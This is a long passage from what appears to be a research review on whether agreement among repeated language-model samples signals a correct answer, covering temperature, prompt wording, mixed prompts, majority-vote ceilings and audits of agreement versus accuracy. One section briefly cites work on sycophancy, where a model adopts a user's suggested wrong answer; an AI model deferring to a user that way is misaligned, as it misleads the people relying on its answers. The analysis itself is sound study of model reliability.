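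Repeated answers at temperature zero are poor evidence that an answer is right. If the set-up produces nearly the same output every time, ten matching answers are little better evidence than one. If the outputs vary, the differences come from rounding errors that change which token is chosen when the top candidates are almost equally likely, so they only indirectly show what other answers the model might produce.

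### Can a higher temperature break up a shared error?

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, ran the most detailed temperature experiment relevant to this question. They tested four open-weight models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming problems, MATH-500 and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They tried 16 to 38 temperatures per question, between 0.075 and 4.2, and usually drew about 1,500 samples at each.

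Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model was always right near temperature zero and became less accurate as the temperature rose. In the second, it was always wrong near zero, improved up to some best temperature, and then got worse. The second pattern shows that samples which all make the same error at a very low temperature may not all make it at a higher one.

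But accuracy can improve as the temperature rises from zero without the right answer becoming the most likely one. In the one-token example, the right answer's probability would rise from 0 at temperature zero to 0.32 at $T = 2$, but A would remain more likely throughout. In a one-token distribution, a right answer that isn't the most likely can never have more than half the probability. If the model is always wrong near temperature zero but right more than half the time at a higher temperature, the most likely answer must have changed, as in the example with four first tokens.

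Orly and colleagues describe a common group of questions that probably includes such cases. The model fails these questions at temperature zero but does best on them at a temperature only slightly higher, with a relatively high success rate. Orly and colleagues suggest that a little randomness is enough to move the model off its usual wrong solution. However, the paper measures only how often samples are right, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers match.

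*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) provides more direct evidence that temperature changes the leading answer. Its experiments varied temperature in steps of 0.1 and measured the accuracy of single samples and of votes over enough samples that the winning answer stabilized. As temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the votes became more accurate and were often most accurate near 1.0.

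A settled vote returns the most probable answer, so its accuracy changes with temperature only if temperature changes which answer is most probable. The rise in accuracy means that a higher temperature replaced wrong answers with right ones in that position more often than the reverse. This is probably the best reason to expect moderate temperatures to help with shared errors on reasoning tasks. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, presumably because an answer that is only slightly more probable than the next needs many samples to win the vote reliably.

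Other experiments count a question as solved if any sample is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally improved GPT-4o-mini's score by this measure on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One correct sample is enough when a program can test each solution, but it would lose a plurality vote to twenty copies of the same mistake.

### How much do short answers change?

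Qwen2.5-7B gave short answers to 500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, many times at three temperatures. The table gives Ali's count of questions with mixed results, which the model got right between 5% and 95% of the time.

| Temperature | Answers per question | Questions with mixed results, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 85 |

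The number more than tripled between the lowest and highest temperature. But even at a temperature of 1.5, the model was almost always right or almost always wrong on 415 of the 500 questions.

A rough calculation shows that many of these must be persistent failures. At temperature zero, none of the 24 models in Ali's larger comparison, including this one, got more than 72.8% of the same questions right, so this model got at least 136 wrong. At most 85 of those can have had mixed results at 1.5, so at least 51 did not. When the answer is a single token, raising the temperature can't make the right answer the most likely one if it wasn't already, so the model presumably still got those 51 wrong more than 95% of the time. Ali's data don't show whether it chose the same wrong option each time.

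Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of Ali's study for a different claim about temperature. They say that sampling one model at a raised temperature reveals at most one pattern, beyond noise, in which the model gets groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali's revised paper no longer reports any such pattern, and its runs with independent seeds include all three temperatures in the table. The test measures which questions the model gets right or wrong together, not whether its wrong answers match.

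In the physics marking study, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Its average fractional error barely changed with temperature, staying between 0.185 and 0.197. In a condition with a false solution, the error was much higher, between 0.358 and 0.369, but again almost the same at every temperature. These averages don't show whether the model gave each answer the same wrong mark every time.

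Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, reports a clearer benefit from high temperature. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the star rating of each of 1,000 restaurant reviews as a single token, in five runs. Each run had its own worked example in the prompt, and the median of the five predictions was the final prediction. When Niimi chose representative examples, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 lowered the average accuracy of single runs from 0.707 to 0.610 but raised the accuracy of the median from 0.714 to 0.762. With random examples, both accuracies fell, from 0.707 to 0.662 for single runs and from 0.735 to 0.718 for the median.

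With representative examples, most of the fall in single-run accuracy at the higher temperature came from the fourth run, which dropped from 0.728 to 0.275. The other four averaged 0.70 at the lower temperature and 0.69 at the higher. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that high temperature made the errors scatter and cancel. With random examples, the fourth run again fell furthest, from 0.692 to 0.501.

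The two fourth runs used different examples but the same random seed. Ali found that giving every question in a run the same seed pushes the answers towards the same letters. Something similar could have happened here if Niimi's program reset the seed for each review, which is unclear from the paper. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about repeated sampling from one prompt.

### Nitarach's competition scores

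Nitarach tested four temperatures with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. His program solved 38 of 50 problems at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1.0, and 37 at 1.2. He concludes that 1.0 is the best setting.

The scores don't support that conclusion. The score for 1.0 is an average of 21 runs, while the others come from one run each. The 21 runs at 1.0 ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and all three single-run scores fall within that range. The run at 0.8 scored above the average for 1.0. The run at 1.2 changed min_p to 0.03 as well as changing the temperature. He would have needed about 45 runs at each of the two temperatures being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5% significance level.

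These scores are also taken after a vote, so they don't measure collision rates. A score could stay the same even if wrong answers became much more varied, as long as the same answers kept winning. Nitarach's claim that high temperature already removes the correlation between errors is based on the estimate that is negative by construction, so it isn't evidence either.

### The missing measurement

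No published experiment appears to have measured one model's wrong-answer collision rate at several temperatures. Most of the studies cited in earlier sections for these rates used one temperature each. Althoubi sampled at 0.6, Zhang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and the SimpleQA test was run at 1. The models and questions also differed, so comparing the results can't reveal the effect of temperature. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* used several temperatures, and agreement between an agent's repeated runs fell from 0.91 at temperature 0 to 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.7. But that score covers everything the agent did, right or wrong.

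Bay and Yearick proposed a suitable experiment but left it for later work. It would use at least 200 problems, with at least 256 samples of each at every setting, and measure the effective number of answers and the accuracy of a settled vote. They predict that settings which make answers more varied will also make the vote more accurate. This prediction could fail as it does in the one-token example, where answers become more varied at higher temperatures but the vote still returns A. Their plan counts right and wrong answers together, so a study of shared errors would need to count the wrong ones separately. Such a study should also compare the same problems at every temperature, because the set of problems with at least two wrong samples will change with temperature.

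Much of the necessary data may already exist. Orly and colleagues drew about 1,500 answers per question at each temperature, including final answers to MATH-500 problems. If they kept the answers as well as the scores, counting which wrong answers match would directly measure the rate at each temperature without running the models again.

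## How does the wording of the prompt change the rate?

Rewording a question can change how often wrong answers match, because the prompt determines which tokens are likely. If every sample uses the new wording, the samples still share one answer distribution, which may be more or less concentrated than the old one. If different samples use different wordings, wrong answers will match less often only if those wordings tend to produce different mistakes.

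Most experiments on wording measure accuracy or the variety of the text. Their results bear on the wrong-answer collision rate only indirectly.

### Agreement on a letter

The order of the options is part of a multiple-choice prompt. In a test for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding gave two models 48 GPQA questions, chosen or arranged so that each letter was the right answer to twelve of them. Each model answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

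| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer, original order | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Questions where the most common answer kept the same content | 35% | 56% |
| Share of most common answers that were D | about 16% | about 15% |

When every prompt lists the options in the same order, samples can give the same wrong answer because the model favors a letter, whatever text is beside it. Suppose a model that can't solve a four-option question picks C 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, regardless of the options' content. If the right answer is B, two wrong samples match 63% of the time. If the options were shuffled separately for each sample and the answers compared by content, two wrong samples would match a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

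Real models aren't that extreme, but near-ties between answers don't easily explain the changes in content. In a separate run on 48 GPQA questions, apparently the same ones, an average of 82% of GPT-4.1-mini's samples on each question gave the most common answer. Yet shuffling the options changed the content of that answer on about two thirds of the questions. A good part of the agreement on letters therefore seems to depend on the order of the options.

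Avoiding D can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the right answer was at D as often in the original order as it is, on average, after a random shuffle. GPT-4.1-mini may have seen the questions in their original order during training, or the fall may be partly chance, since the 95% intervals (0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41) overlap. A mistake in converting the answer key to the new orders would also lower accuracy, though nothing in the paper points to one. Ding measured accuracy and whether the winning content changed, but not how often wrong answers matched.

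Models can also agree on a letter when the options have no content. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between different models, measured by Cohen's κ, was as high as 0.35. Cohen's κ corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared bias towards one letter can't explain this agreement. Something in the strings must push different models towards the same choice. The experiment compared different models on a task without right answers, so it doesn't give a collision rate for repeated samples from one model.

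### The same question with and without options

Althoubi found much higher collision rates on multiple-choice questions than on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. But the questions differed in subject as well as format, so the gap combines both effects. Separating them requires asking the same questions in both formats.

Listing answer options in the prompt could raise or lower the rate. In the driving problem, a list that includes 45, the most common wrong answer, can lead samples with arithmetic slips to choose it, so more errors match. If the list left out 45, a model that reached it would find no matching option and might check its method, which could remove the shared error.

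Open-ended answers can also be as concentrated as multiple-choice ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 128 problems from each of two mathematics sets, sampled each problem 200 times, and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples, depending on the model, so at least 42% of pairs of wrong samples would match for the lowest model and at least 76% for the highest. On AIME, the most common answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong samples. These ranges exclude problems where the right answer was most common, so they are probably higher than an average over all errors.

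### Suggested answers, false premises and anchors

An answer suggested in the prompt can influence every sample. In the flatter version of the opening example, the right answer has probability 0.3 and five wrong answers have 0.14 each. Suppose the user adds "I think it's 12", one of the wrong answers, and the model adopts the suggestion in 30% of samples and otherwise answers as before. The probability of 12 rises to 0.40, and that of the right answer falls to 0.21. The collision rate rises from 0.20 to 0.32, and a vote over many samples now returns 12 instead of the right answer.

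Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, as one reason why agreement can take priority over truth. The 30% in the example is invented, and the real share surely depends on the model, the question and how confident the user sounds.

A false premise in the prompt can make every direct answer wrong without making the wrong answers more alike. If the prompt asks what year a scientist won a prize she never won, any sample that gives a year is wrong. Those samples will probably often give the same year if she won a similar prize in a well-known year, and give different years if no year stands out.

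A numerical anchor is a number that influences an estimate, such as the 5,000 in "Is it more or less than 5,000?" Estimates rarely match exactly, so an anchor's effect would appear as a shift in the average error rather than as identical wrong answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič's revised prompt produced such a shift for Qwen3-8B, though the revision wasn't an anchor. If an anchor moved every estimate in the same direction, averaging couldn't remove its effect.

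### Asking for reasoning

Telling a model to reason step by step can make a shared error less likely by changing how the model solves the problem. In Ding's data, 17 people each ran the same questions on GPT-4.1-mini with a direct prompt and with a step-by-step one. The share of correct samples was 6.7 percentage points higher with the step-by-step prompt on GPQA and 6.9 points higher on AIME. The most common answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as it changed from right to wrong.

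Switching from the direct prompt to the step-by-step one hardly changed average agreement, which went from 0.80 to 0.79 on GPQA and from 0.58 to 0.61 on AIME. But the samples agreed on wrong answers less often. On GPQA, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer in 59% of batches with either prompt. That answer was wrong in 39% of those batches with the direct prompt and 28% with the step-by-step one. The share of all batches in which at least 80% of the samples gave the same wrong answer therefore fell from about 23% to about 17%.

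This is a count of errors that dominate a batch, not a collision rate, so the collision rate among the remaining wrong answers could still have risen, as it did when Althoubi switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. Each person also wrote their own prompts, so the two versions may have differed in more than the instruction to reason.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

If a prompt lets the model abstain, the effect on the collision rate depends on which wrong answers the abstentions replace. In the opening example, the right answer had probability 0.3, the leading wrong answer 0.5, and four other wrong answers 0.05 each.

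| What the abstentions replace | Wrong-answer collision rate | Chance that two samples give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| All four minor wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Half of the leading wrong answer | 0.36 | 0.07 |

If the model abstains mainly when it would have given one of several scattered answers, the collision rate rises to 1, although shared errors are no more common than before. If it abstains when it would have given the leading wrong answer, the collision rate and the frequency of shared errors both fall, and the right answer wins the vote.

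Prompts that allow abstention seem less likely to help with the most stubborn errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample may show little of the uncertainty that would lead it to abstain. This is a conjecture, and a prompt that rewarded abstention strongly enough might still get the model to abstain. Some models rarely abstain on their own. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 99.1% of the questions on SimpleQA, rightly or wrongly.

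### The arithmetic of mixed prompts

With all of these changes, every sample still uses the same prompt. Suppose instead that half the samples use one prompt and half use another. For simplicity, both prompts produce wrong answers equally often. With the first prompt, 80% of the wrong samples give answer A and 20% give B. With the second, 20% give A and 80% give B.

Two wrong samples from the same prompt match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two wrong samples from different prompts match with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If each sample uses a randomly chosen prompt, the wrong answers divide evenly between A and B, so the match rate is 0.50.

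For $m$ equally common prompts with equal error rates, the rate in the mixture is

$$C_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{m}\,C_{\text{within}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) C_{\text{across}}$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average rate for two samples from the same prompt and $C_{\text{across}}$ the average for two from different prompts. As the number of prompts grows, the rate approaches $C_{\text{across}}$. If every prompt splits its errors 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of A, this is also 0.68, and even a hundred prompts would make no difference.

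Mixing samples from two prompts can make a vote return the right answer even when neither prompt would do so alone. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.40 with each prompt, but one prompt gives wrong answer A probability 0.48 and wrong answer B 0.12, while the other reverses these two figures. A large vote with either prompt alone then returns a wrong answer. In an equal mixture, A and B have 0.30 each and the right answer still has 0.40, so it wins.

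But a weak prompt can undo this benefit. If the second prompt lowered the probability of the right answer to 0.1 and gave A and B 0.45 each, the mixture's probabilities would be 0.25 for the right answer, about 0.29 for B and about 0.47 for A, so A would be the most common answer.

### Do different prompts favour different mistakes?

Small changes in wording can affect which questions a model answers correctly. In *CHOIR*, Dong, Wang and colleagues told models to answer as a particular kind of person and found that even changing that person's pronouns could change which questions they got right. They measured accuracy, so this doesn't show that the wrong answers differed too.

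The best evidence that the most common answer differs between prompts comes from the GPT-4.1 data in which each person wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer changed between batches of the same question 40% of the time on GPQA and 82% of the time on AIME. Some changes will occur by chance when two answers are about equally likely. But on GPQA, the most common answer changed 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the samples in a batch had given it.

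Chance can't plausibly explain that 17%. If an answer had a probability of only 0.5, at least 49 of 50 samples would agree on it in fewer than one in a trillion batches. The batches must have come from different answer distributions. Differences in the prompts are the obvious reason, though differences in the model version or in how people's programs extracted the answers could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues counted changes between right and wrong answers together with changes from one wrong answer to another, so we still don't know how often samples from different prompts give the same wrong answer.

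Temperature seems to have a much smaller effect than wording. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed for only 2.9% of question-model pairs. The comparison is rough because their questions had only two possible answers and the models were different.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) are more pessimistic about mixing prompts. In *Beyond Consensus*, they report that rewording a question without changing its meaning doesn't raise the ceiling on majority voting, because "error correlations are identical". The term usually refers to correlations in whether answers are correct. If it does here, the correlations may mostly reflect how hard the questions are, and a hard question is likely to stay hard after rewording.

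Still, the vote's failure to improve suggests that rewording does not often change which wrong answer is most common, since votes should improve if it did. Fadnavis and colleagues get better results from a model that reads all the chains of reasoning and combines correct steps from them. According to their abstract, this can recover the right answer even when every chain ended in the same wrong one.

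### Votes over several prompts

Nitarach tested mixtures of prompts in his olympiad program. He wrote three alternatives to his original prompt: one told the model to try small cases first, one to work backwards, and one to classify the problem before solving it. He then divided eight attempts at each problem among the four prompts.

The three alternative prompts scored 37, 39 and 36 respectively when each was used for all eight attempts, while the original prompt averaged 39.3. The table compares each mixture's score with the average score of its prompts, weighted by how many attempts used each one.

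| Attempts with each prompt (original, small cases, backwards, classify) | Weighted average of separate scores | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 38.6 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 38.2 | 40 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 37.8 | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that performance falls with each increase in prompt variety, but two of the three mixtures beat the original prompt's average. All three beat the weighted average of their component prompts, by a mean of 1.1 points, so mixing may have helped offset the weaker prompts. But that gain is only about one standard error, because each mixture and each alternative prompt ran once.

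Another of his prompts, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, 38 and 34 in three runs, so a single run can be unreliable. He also tried the equal mixture at a temperature of 0.5, where varied prompts should help most. It scored 36 in a single run, and the original prompt scored 38, also in a single run. His experiments measured only accuracy after a vote, so they don't show whether varied prompts made wrong answers match less often.

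In a larger study of prompt variation, Wang, Chen and colleagues added roles, problem-solving instructions or suggested ideas to the prompt, then checked whether at least one of 100 samples was right. When four models supplied the ideas, GPT-4o-mini's score on this measure rose from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro and from 73% to 79% on MATH. Relevant ideas helped most. Unrelated ones, such as suggestions for baking recipes, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word.

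On MMLU-Pro, 21.5% of questions had no right answer in 100 samples with the original prompt, and varying the prompt reduced this to 13%. This suggests that new prompts can produce answers that the original prompt almost never does. But one right answer in 100 samples is enough to remove a question from this group. On a ten-option question, a model could get one by spreading its guesses while still giving its most common wrong answer in most samples.

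Under majority voting on MATH, the varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over direct sampling. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that a large vote returns the most probable answer, so the right answer has to be the most probable one, not just possible. They also found that varied prompts generally made the text of the solutions less similar, but text similarity measures general diversity rather than how often samples give the same wrong answer.

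*ELPO* (2025) reports a better result for voting, with mixtures of prompts consistently beating single prompts. It first searches for several prompts that perform well, then gives the stronger ones more weight. This avoids the loss from weak prompts that probably affected Nitarach's mixtures. But *ELPO* measures accuracy, which better prompts could raise without making the errors more varied.

Niimi's experiment with restaurant reviews also varied the prompt, giving each run its own worked example. Niimi compared the combined answer from five runs with the answer from a single prompt containing five examples. Niimi did not compare it with five runs that shared one example, so any gain could have come from combining five answers rather than from varying the prompt.

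Voting over several prompts can also make answers more stable without making them more accurate. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on labeling texts with differently worded prompts that meant the same thing. The model's reliability score rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with a vote over five and 0.95 with ten. The researchers caution that this doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct. If most wordings lead to the same wrong label, adding more wordings makes that label more likely to win the vote.

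### Asking for several answers at once

Telling a model to vary its answers may not work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), whose title states its overall finding, tests several ways of asking. One prompt reports the model's past behaviour, such as choosing the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and asks for the intended distribution instead. Other prompts name the problem, give 20 varied examples, or set out a procedure for drawing at random. These tasks measure general diversity rather than repeated wrong answers, since no digit is wrong.

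Balancing answers across runs is difficult partly because each run has no access to the answers from the others. When a model gives several answers in a single response, however, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask a model for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. They report that this produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing, without a loss of factual accuracy. They attribute the lack of variety in ordinary responses partly to training on human preferences, because people who rate responses tend to favour familiar text.

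When a prompt asks for several different answers with probabilities, the answers in one list aren't independent samples. If a factual question has one right answer, a list of five different answers contains at least four wrong ones, which can't match because the prompt requires them to differ. A vote that counted each answer once would be useless, so it would have to use the stated probabilities. The model would still repeat an error across lists if it gave the same wrong answer a probability of 0.6 in each one. Comparing the highest-rated answers from separate calls would test for this.

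*Gacha Decoding* (2026) asks the model for random samples from its full distribution of responses, while *Creative Priming* (2026) asks for samples from the tail, meaning the less likely responses. Unlikely responses may suit a poem, but on a factual question the tail would leave out the right answer whenever the model already favoured it.

Even in creative writing, the added variety can come with lower quality. In *Creative Priming*, the list prompt lowered a judge's quality score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The paper's method, which puts a different creative cue in each prompt, scored above direct prompting on all four models but produced less variety than the list prompt. Combining the two gave the best overall scores for creativity.

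Two other papers used such prompts on questions with many right answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) measured diversity and the share of right answers, and found that list prompts could be combined with a method that restores some of a model's layers to their state before later training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the possible answers a model could list. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 93.8% of them when asked for up to 100 answers with probabilities, and 92.4% when asked simply for all the answers. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with the first prompt and 92.8% with the second. Much of the benefit of these prompts may therefore come from asking for a list, with the probabilities adding little.

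## What is agreement between samples worth?

Agreement between samples is good evidence that the most common answer is right when the model repeats right answers much more often than wrong ones. Whether it does depends on the model and the question, and drawing more samples doesn't change that.

### Where a vote ends up

As the number of samples grows, the share that gives each answer approaches that answer's probability. A plurality vote therefore converges on the most probable answer, right or wrong. Over a set of questions, the vote's accuracy converges on the share of questions whose most probable answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*.

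The table shows how this works in the two versions of the opening example. The right answer has probability 0.3 in both. In one version, a single wrong answer has probability 0.5 and four others have 0.05 each. In the other, five wrong answers have 0.14 each. The vote breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Vote is right, one wrong answer at 0.5 | Vote is right, five wrong answers at 0.14 | At least one sample is right, either version |
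|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 28% | 40% | 83% |
| 25 | 13% | 70% | over 99.9% |

With 100 samples, the vote in the first version is right only about 1% of the time, even though about 30 of the samples give the right answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide a vote's errors into two kinds. Either the most probable answer is itself wrong, or the sampled winner differs from the most probable answer by chance. For a question with two possible answers, they show that the probability $V$ of a chance difference is limited by

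$$V \le e^{-2m(q-1/2)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of samples and $q$ the probability that one sample is right. If $q$ is 0.3, $V$ is at most 14% with 25 samples and 0.03% with 101. More samples always reduce $V$. That helps when the most probable answer is right, but when it is wrong, chance is the only way the vote can ever be right.

The number of samples a vote needs depends on the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. With about 50 samples, an answer with probability 0.5 beats one with probability 0.3 in about 95% of votes. If the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.30, reaching 95% takes about 700 samples. Bay and Yearick suggest drawing roughly as many samples as the effective number of answers, which seems too few as a general rule. In the first version of the example, the effective number of answers is 2.9, yet the vote's accuracy falls by more than half between 5 and 25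 samples.

### Which of Condorcet's conditions fails?

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for trusting a majority. It assumes that jurors choose between two options, vote independently, and each have the same probability of being right, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a jury of 5 and 85% of the time in a jury of 25.

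Condorcet's jury theorem requires that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Samples from one model meet the first condition on any single question, but they fail the second on questions the model is more likely to get wrong. On those questions, adding samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 samples is right 15% of the time.

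With more than two possible answers, the requirement is weaker, because the right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one. In the flatter version of the example, the right answer has a probability of only 0.3 but is still the most probable.

Across a whole test, the same failure can look like a lack of independence. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions in a two-option test, and with probability 0.1 on the other 30%. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote's accuracy converges on 70%, whereas applying the theorem to the model's average success rate of 66% would predict accuracy close to 100%. Bay and Yearick describe this as correlation between the voters, because samples on one question share its success rate.

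Both descriptions give the same 70%, but the word "correlation" can suggest the wrong remedy. The samples are already independent on each question, so fresh random seeds or separate sessions won't improve the vote. The vote improves only if the right answer becomes the most probable one on more questions.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Voting can fail on many problems that a model sometimes gets right. The log of 256 samples on each of 500 MATH problems, all from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has a median of about 13 effective answers. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The most common answer was right on 45% of problems, and the vote had reached about that level by 64 samples. At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of problems, so on about 43% of problems the model produced the right answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote.

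The title of Bay and Yearick's paper says that more sampling can hurt. That is true for individual problems whose most probable answer is wrong, but the average accuracy of the vote in this log rose and then levelled off.

A better way of choosing among the samples probably could not recover the whole 43% either. In 256 attempts, a model may sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a right answer that appears only once is very hard to pick out. On a four-option test the comparison would mean even less, since random guessing would almost certainly produce the right letter at least once in 256 tries.

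Larger models leave a smaller gap between the share of problems where some sample is right and the share where the vote is right, at least on easier problems. Bay and Yearick also analysed a log with 10,000 samples per problem on the GSM8K word problems. Both models in the log gave the right answer at least once on essentially every problem, while the vote was right on 87% of problems for Llama-3-8B and 97% for Llama-3-70B.

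### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna measured how voting changes accuracy on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. He drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from two small models and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
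| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions and still raised the average, because its gains were larger than its losses. Accuracy on a question falls by 10 points if the right answer has probability 0.1 and loses the vote, but rises by 60 points if the right answer has probability 0.4 and wins.

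The 56.6% is less damaging than it sounds because it mostly reflects how often the model's most common answer is wrong, which on a test this hard is most of the time. Voting over all 64 samples lowers accuracy on a question exactly when the vote is wrong and at least one sample is right. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 of the 198 questions, and voting lowered accuracy on 112 of them.

Voting still helps slightly when someone can't tell the two kinds of question apart, but taking 64 times as many samples raised Qwen's accuracy by only 2.7 points. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm his early findings, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama-3-8B is a weak test case, since random guessing would score 25%.

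### How much should agreement raise confidence?

Suppose 45 of 50 samples give the same answer. How much this should raise a user's confidence in that answer depends on how often the model is right overall and how much more often such agreement occurs when the most common answer is right than when it is wrong.

The largest test of this is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which audits 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. The samples form 5,300 batches of 50, each containing one model's answers to one question asked by one person. For every batch, Ding recorded how much the samples agreed and whether the most common answer was right. He then calculated the rank correlation between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both rank the batches identically.

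The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was mostly higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), which fits the rates at which wrong answers match. Mistakes on AIME tend to be spread over many numbers, so wrong answers seldom reach high agreement, and high agreement is a better sign that an answer is right.

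The table gives results for GPQA with a direct question. The last column is a calculation from the published averages.

| Model | Batches with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer right in those batches | Right in the other batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Its samples reached 80% agreement in about 83% of the batches where the most common answer was right, but also in about 71% of those where it was wrong, so high agreement multiplied the odds that the most common answer was right by only about 1.2. For GPT-4.1-mini, the shares were about 76% and 47%, and the factor was 1.6.

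These data come from the graduate course whose participants wrote their own prompts, and there is no record of the model versions or dates. The participants may also have shared code, and the analysis counts unreadable answers as wrong. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the confident errors, and the order of the options could explain some of the agreement.

To check the main result, Ding reran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 48 GPQA questions with one prompt and recorded model versions. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement, 0.89 against 0.82. So the finding that the larger model agrees with itself more without being more accurate doesn't depend on the course data. The rerun was too small to confirm the other finding, that the larger model's agreement is a worse guide to correctness.

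Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. When agreement was at least 80%, the most common answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74 for Sonnet, well above any of the GPT-4.1 results. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the same level of agreement can be much stronger evidence of a correct answer from one model than from another.

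Bahuguna's two small models also differ in how well agreement predicted accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most common answer was right on 53% of questions when at least three quarters of the samples gave it, and on about 30% of the rest. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 29% and 32%. Llama's high-agreement group has only 35 questions, so the true figure for that group could easily be anywhere between 14% and 44%. Agreement was little help in judging whether Llama was right, but these results don't show that high agreement is a bad sign.

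The effect of a model's overall accuracy is clearest on easier questions. Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited by Bahuguna, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions that these models get right about 90% of the time. About 60% of the models' errors stayed mostly the same when the researchers reworded the question, so consistent errors would make up only about 6% of all answers. If the models gave most of their right answers just as consistently, perhaps 6% to 8% of their consistent answers were wrong, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The test used reworded questions rather than repeated samples, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

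Voting can also fail to help a stronger model. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and a vote among them scored 77.4%. Saluru argues that the model misreads a scene in the same way in two or more runs. That is plausible, but the vote scored only about one point, or roughly two questions, below the average of the runs. The runs gave identical answers on 141 questions, so a vote could make a difference on only the other 31.

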